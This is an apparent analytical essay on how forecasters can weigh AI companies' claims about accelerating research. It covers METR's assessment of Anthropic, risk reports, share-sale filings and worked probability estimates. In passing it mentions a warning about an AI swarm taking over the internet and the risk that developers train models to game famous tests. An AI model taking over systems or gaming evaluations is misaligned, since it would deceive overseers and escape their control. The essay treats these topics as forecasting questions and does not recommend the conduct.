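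The suspicion that warnings about AI serve commercial interests has precedents. In February 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and the next month it set up a for-profit arm to raise money. That November it released the full model, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In March 2023 Elon Musk registered his own AI company and signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models.

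Advertising doesn't fully explain the warnings, however. In 2026, Altman and Amodei both softened their warnings about jobs as their share sales approached. If frightening people were simply good for business, they should have kept those up too. Perhaps a threat to jobs annoys customers and voters, while a danger that only careful companies can manage makes those companies look good. Or they may have changed their minds because the employment figures had hardly moved.

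The companies' actions are better evidence than their statements. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped training the model involved, according to Semafor. Altman also announced that OpenAI wouldn't go public this year because it had too much safety work to do. The delay is expensive for a company that spends far more than it earns, although it also lets OpenAI avoid publishing its losses while a stronger rival is selling shares. Anthropic continued with its own share sale.

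More than a thousand AI workers, many of whom had shares at stake, had signed a petition in July for slower development. But OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the petition, so signing it took little courage. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, has given similar warnings from a university. Neither needs customers to think AI is powerful, so their warnings are harder to dismiss, but they don't have Amodei's inside knowledge of the laboratories.

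The two readings lead to quite different estimates. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that progress inside the laboratories has sped up sharply, and a 40% chance that Amodei would publish such an essay if it had. On the first reading, the chance that he would publish it otherwise is perhaps 5%, so the likelihood ratio is 8 and her estimate rises to 89%. On the second reading, that chance is perhaps 25%, so the ratio is 1.6 and her estimate rises to 62%. If she can't choose between the readings and uses the midpoint, 15%, her estimate rises to about 73%. She shouldn't raise it further for Musk, who was responding to the essay, and should raise it only a little for Altman and Hassabis, who can see their own laboratories' progress but had the same reasons as Amodei to speak up.

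In November, the month of the share sale, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which reports that outside evaluators have started work at Anthropic and proposes a law with speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or part of its lead, for its mission, which would be a costly signal if outsiders could see the dates and the sums.

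His warning about a swarm taking over the internet points to some time between March and September 2027. He wrote that it "could" happen if the safeguards were missing, so if it doesn't happen by then, that won't show he was wrong.

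## Checking a claim without trusting the speaker

Nobody can yet test Amodei's warning about a takeover of the internet, but outsiders can already test some of what AI companies said in 2026 without trusting the companies. Other claims rest on data that only the company has seen. For any piece of evidence, a forecaster can ask how much of it would still be valid if the speaker were lying.

### Five kinds of evidence

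A computer-checked proof requires the least trust in the speaker. In November 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated answers to two old mathematical questions. One disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, about how short a path along the edges of a many-sided solid can be. The other settled how many steps the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, needs in the standard model of such calculations. Gil Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026) and Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) report that both proofs passed Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line. Anyone can run Lean, so a sceptic only has to confirm that the statement it checked is the one OpenAI announced.

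Lean can't show how many other problems the system failed to solve, or what resources the search used. A true theorem may also change very little. For a signal of a million numbers, the usual method takes roughly 20 million steps and the new result implies about 4.5 million, but both counts leave out constant factors that could cancel the saving. The proofs settle a claim about what the system can do, but they don't show when anything else will happen.

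Measurements by outsiders are another way to check a claim. METR gives AI systems tasks that it has also timed people on, and calculates a time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time. In November it reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and said they were doubling every 3.6 months. A model with that horizon would fail at half of the three-day jobs it was given, so a manager couldn't leave it alone with one.

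The research group Epoch AI merges many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on it in November, five points above the previous record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain is roughly four months of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures and compared how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

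Measurements like these show how fast AI is improving on tests, but they mostly cover publicly available models, and the labs have stronger ones.

A company writes its own securities filings, but investors can sue over false statements in them. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended S-1 showed an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a $974 million profit in the second. This supersedes Mowshowitz's conclusion that the company was profitable, which was based on the first half of the year. Although a filing is good evidence of what customers paid last quarter, it is poor evidence of what they will pay in 2030.

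When a company measures itself, it picks the tasks, does the counting and decides what to publish. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them without help, up from 23% in March. To its credit, OpenAI also published the agents' 25% success rate on jobs writing the code that serves models, compared with 79% on jobs monitoring training runs.

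The agents' overall success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose they consistently succeed at 80% of monitoring jobs and 20% of coding jobs. If staff learn this and raise monitoring from 10% to 45% of the jobs they hand over, the overall success rate climbs from 26% to 47%. Staff might also hand over harder jobs as they come to trust the agents, which would hide real progress.

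Interviews depend entirely on the speaker's word, but they are useful for finding explanations that nobody thought to measure. When METR interviewed Anthropic's staff this autumn, one researcher described how people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for faster progress. However, METR's earlier experiment on programmers showed that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

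The most reliable evidence tends to be the least relevant to when transformative AI will arrive. For example, a proof checked in Lean is almost certainly correct but contains no forecast, while an engineer's prediction that AI will run the laboratory by 2028 is directly relevant but may be wrong.

### Is AI speeding up Anthropic's own research?

Amodei's statement in September that AI was advancing "drastically faster" gave outsiders nothing to measure. Anthropic's safety policy contains a more precise version. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company must treat AI research as dangerously accelerated if a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if its models improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the old pace. The second test also requires that AI plausibly account for a substantial part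 of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to speed up further.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It had also given METR a private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". People who read only the public version didn't learn how close the estimate was to two.

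METR then examined the company for eleven weeks from August 12. It saw training data, staffing figures and test scores for unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews, but it didn't try the unreleased models itself. In the resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

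The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

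The same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR calculated that figures in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold by July 15, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

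Meanwhile Anthropic was revising its S-1. Zinner compares the three versions:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | It had failed to notice one in time in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold, judging by its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and not by what it had observed from current models |

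The day before the last version, Anthropic wrote that it didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it wasn't certain. Both statements can be true, because Mythos 5.2 could fall short of the threshold even if Anthropic expects later models to cross it. The policy sensibly lets Anthropic act on an expectation, since a speed-up appears in test scores only after the research behind them is finished. But outsiders can't check an expectation, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models.

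### An interest in a lower number

A reader who assumed that AI companies always exaggerate would have marked the August report down, and would have been wrong.

Anthropic had reasons to prefer a low figure. Crossing the threshold triggers plans the company set itself, including plans to record all critical AI development, do ambitious security research and systematically test whether its models are safe. It also invites attention from regulators. People read a risk report to find out whether a company is dangerous, while they read an S-1 to decide whether to buy shares. An investor paying for AI that builds better AI might welcome the same speed-up that would worry a regulator.

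An earlier error also favored Anthropic. METR's (2026) review of the company's February risk report found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk from AI automating research was very low, but only because of other evidence that had come out since.

None of this proves that Anthropic deliberately slanted the August report. The 1.97 figure is below 2, and the company thought it was probably an overestimate. Anthropic had also published a great deal that it didn't have to, as Mowshowitz acknowledged in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The change from August to November may reflect newer models.

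To see how much each document counts as evidence, suppose a forecaster considers the claim that in October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving at least 1.5 times as fast as they had before October 2025, mainly because of AI. She starts by giving it a 25% chance, because even well-informed people expected less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The percentages below are rough judgments, and each takes into account the evidence in the rows above it.

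| Document | Chance of seeing it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Her estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 33% |
| METR's assessment | 70% | 10% | 7 | 78% |
| METR's review of the August report | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 81% |
| Anthropic's November 10 filing | 45% | 35% | 1.3 | 84% |

METR's assessment provides most of the evidence, since METR had seen the data and had nothing to gain from the share sale. According to Mowshowitz, its staff hadn't expected a large acceleration. The review adds little because the same group wrote it from the same data. The filing also adds little, because Anthropic expressly based its decision on the future and investors hoped to hear of a speed-up.

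The result depends on how much she trusts METR. If she thinks METR had a 25% chance of reporting the same thing about a false claim, she ends up 68% confident that the claim is true.

News coverage shouldn't change a reader's judgment of the claim, because most stories, including Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), are based on METR's assessment. Scripps News reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted that METR limited this finding to well-specified tasks.

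### Where outside checks are weak

Once a test becomes famous, companies have a reason to train for it. A school that drills its pupils on old exam papers will raise their marks by more than it raises their knowledge, and an AI developer can do the same without cheating. The problem is worse for AI because companies train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. It works best on tasks a computer can mark, and those tasks are also the easiest to put in a test.

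METR's November update included some tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone who saw only the 27-hour horizon would think much more highly of AI's research ability.

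Tests can also fail to show progress. The best models already score near the top on Anthropic's own tests of research tasks, so a better model has little room to score higher. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives this as one reason the company was less sure than before that the risk was low.

Evaluators also depend on the companies they judge. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, but Anthropic supplied free computing and could decline individual requests for data. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of an earlier review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but it didn't, and asked for only minor changes.

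An evaluator who embarrasses a company may lose access to it, much as a bank analyst who criticises a client may cost the bank its next fee. It is reassuring that METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and still got deeper access in August. A group whose work matters more when AI is dangerous may also lean towards finding danger. This bias is harder to rule out, though METR did agree in May that the risk was very low.

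The redactions are a bigger problem, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that this made METR's work harder to check, and that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". The redactions don't suggest that the hidden evidence contradicts METR's main conclusions, although a buyer in Milgrom's model would take the silence as bad news. Anthropic has an innocent reason for withholding the evidence, and METR was free to give those conclusions. But the redactions do leave METR as the only outside check on the hidden evidence.

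More checks would help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to admit evaluators from several organisations. If two of them independently reached the same view from the hidden data, the second review would add much more than METR's own review did. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Anthropic could also promise to publish the redacted evidence in two years, when it would be little use to rivals.

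The largest gap is between what happens inside a laboratory and what happens in the economy. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. In informal polls in October, they thought the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Yet its models were improving only about twice as fast, and payroll data up to the first quarter of 2026 showed no clear effect on jobs. Each figure may be roughly right, but the effects are smaller on measures closer to what people outside the laboratory would notice.

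People disagree about how much more research gets done when researchers produce more code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the code is as good as before, eight times as much of it implies that coding tools alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of his colleagues disagree. One reader replied that a team may test more ideas but find good ones about as often as it used to.

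Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the opposite direction, from the doubling of progress back to the researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, reasons as follows:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
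2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so after several months the speed-up has to be larger, perhaps 10 times.

This is close to the 12 times in the staff polls, but the answer depends heavily on the second step. If methods must improve by a factor of 2.5 and researchers' work counts for half, that work must speed up 6.3 times (2.5²). The figure falls to 4 (2.5^1.5) if their work counts for two-thirds, and rises to about 16 (2.5³) if it counts for a third. Nobody has measured the share well enough to choose among these figures.

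Cotra points out that simply extrapolating the doubling gives superintelligence within a year. That claim would apply only to the laboratories, though, and hospitals and insurers would still have to reorganise.

### A procedure, and one claim to try it on

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said there was a more than 60% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026). A forecaster could check a timeline claim like this in six steps.

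1. Restate the claim so that it can fail. Anthropic's safety policy suggests a test: by December 31, 2028, some developer has an AI system that could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The rest of the economy could look much the same on that date, so this is a claim about laboratories and not about transformative AI.

2. Find its original source. X-Risk Daily took the figure from Axios, which was reporting on Clark. Its headline is about AI research, but the sentence underneath refers to research and development in general, which would include drugs and aircraft. The forecaster should look up Clark's own words before relying on either.

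3. Count the independent sources. Clark and Amodei helped to found the same company and see the same data, so they count as about one source. Cotra, Mowshowitz and the newspapers all rely on METR's assessment. OpenAI has its own data and aims for an automated researcher by March 2028, but it has the same kind of interest as Anthropic. Public test results are a third source.

4. Ask what the speaker would say if the claim were false. Clark owns part of a company that plans to automate AI research, and nobody can prove him wrong before 2029. But he did give a number and a date, which many enthusiasts avoid. The forecaster might guess that he would make the prediction 70% of the time if it were true and 45% if it were false, which raises her estimate from 20% to 28%. If she thinks METR's findings were twice as likely in a world where Clark turns out to be right, her estimate rises to 44%.

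5. Do the arithmetic on what must follow, as Odlyzko did with railway revenue. If time horizons start at 27 hours and keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach about 3,300 hours by the end of 2028, which is over a year and a half of full-time work. If they double every seven months, they will reach only about 320 hours, or eight weeks. The faster path would make Clark's prediction plausible, at least for work that a computer can mark. If the slower path holds, he is probably wrong. Faster research should also show up outside the companies, for example in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, which METR researchers examined for signs of acceleration in August.

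6. Set a date for review. By the end of 2027 the faster path leads to a horizon of about 330 hours and the slower one to just under 100, so she can tell them apart a year before Clark's deadline. She should also check whether METR's staff have yet found an AI-designed test useful. At the start of 2029 she can score both forecasts by squaring how far each was from the truth, with a lower score being better. If no such system exists, Clark's 60% scores 0.36 and her 44% scores 0.19. If one does, he scores 0.16 and she scores 0.31.
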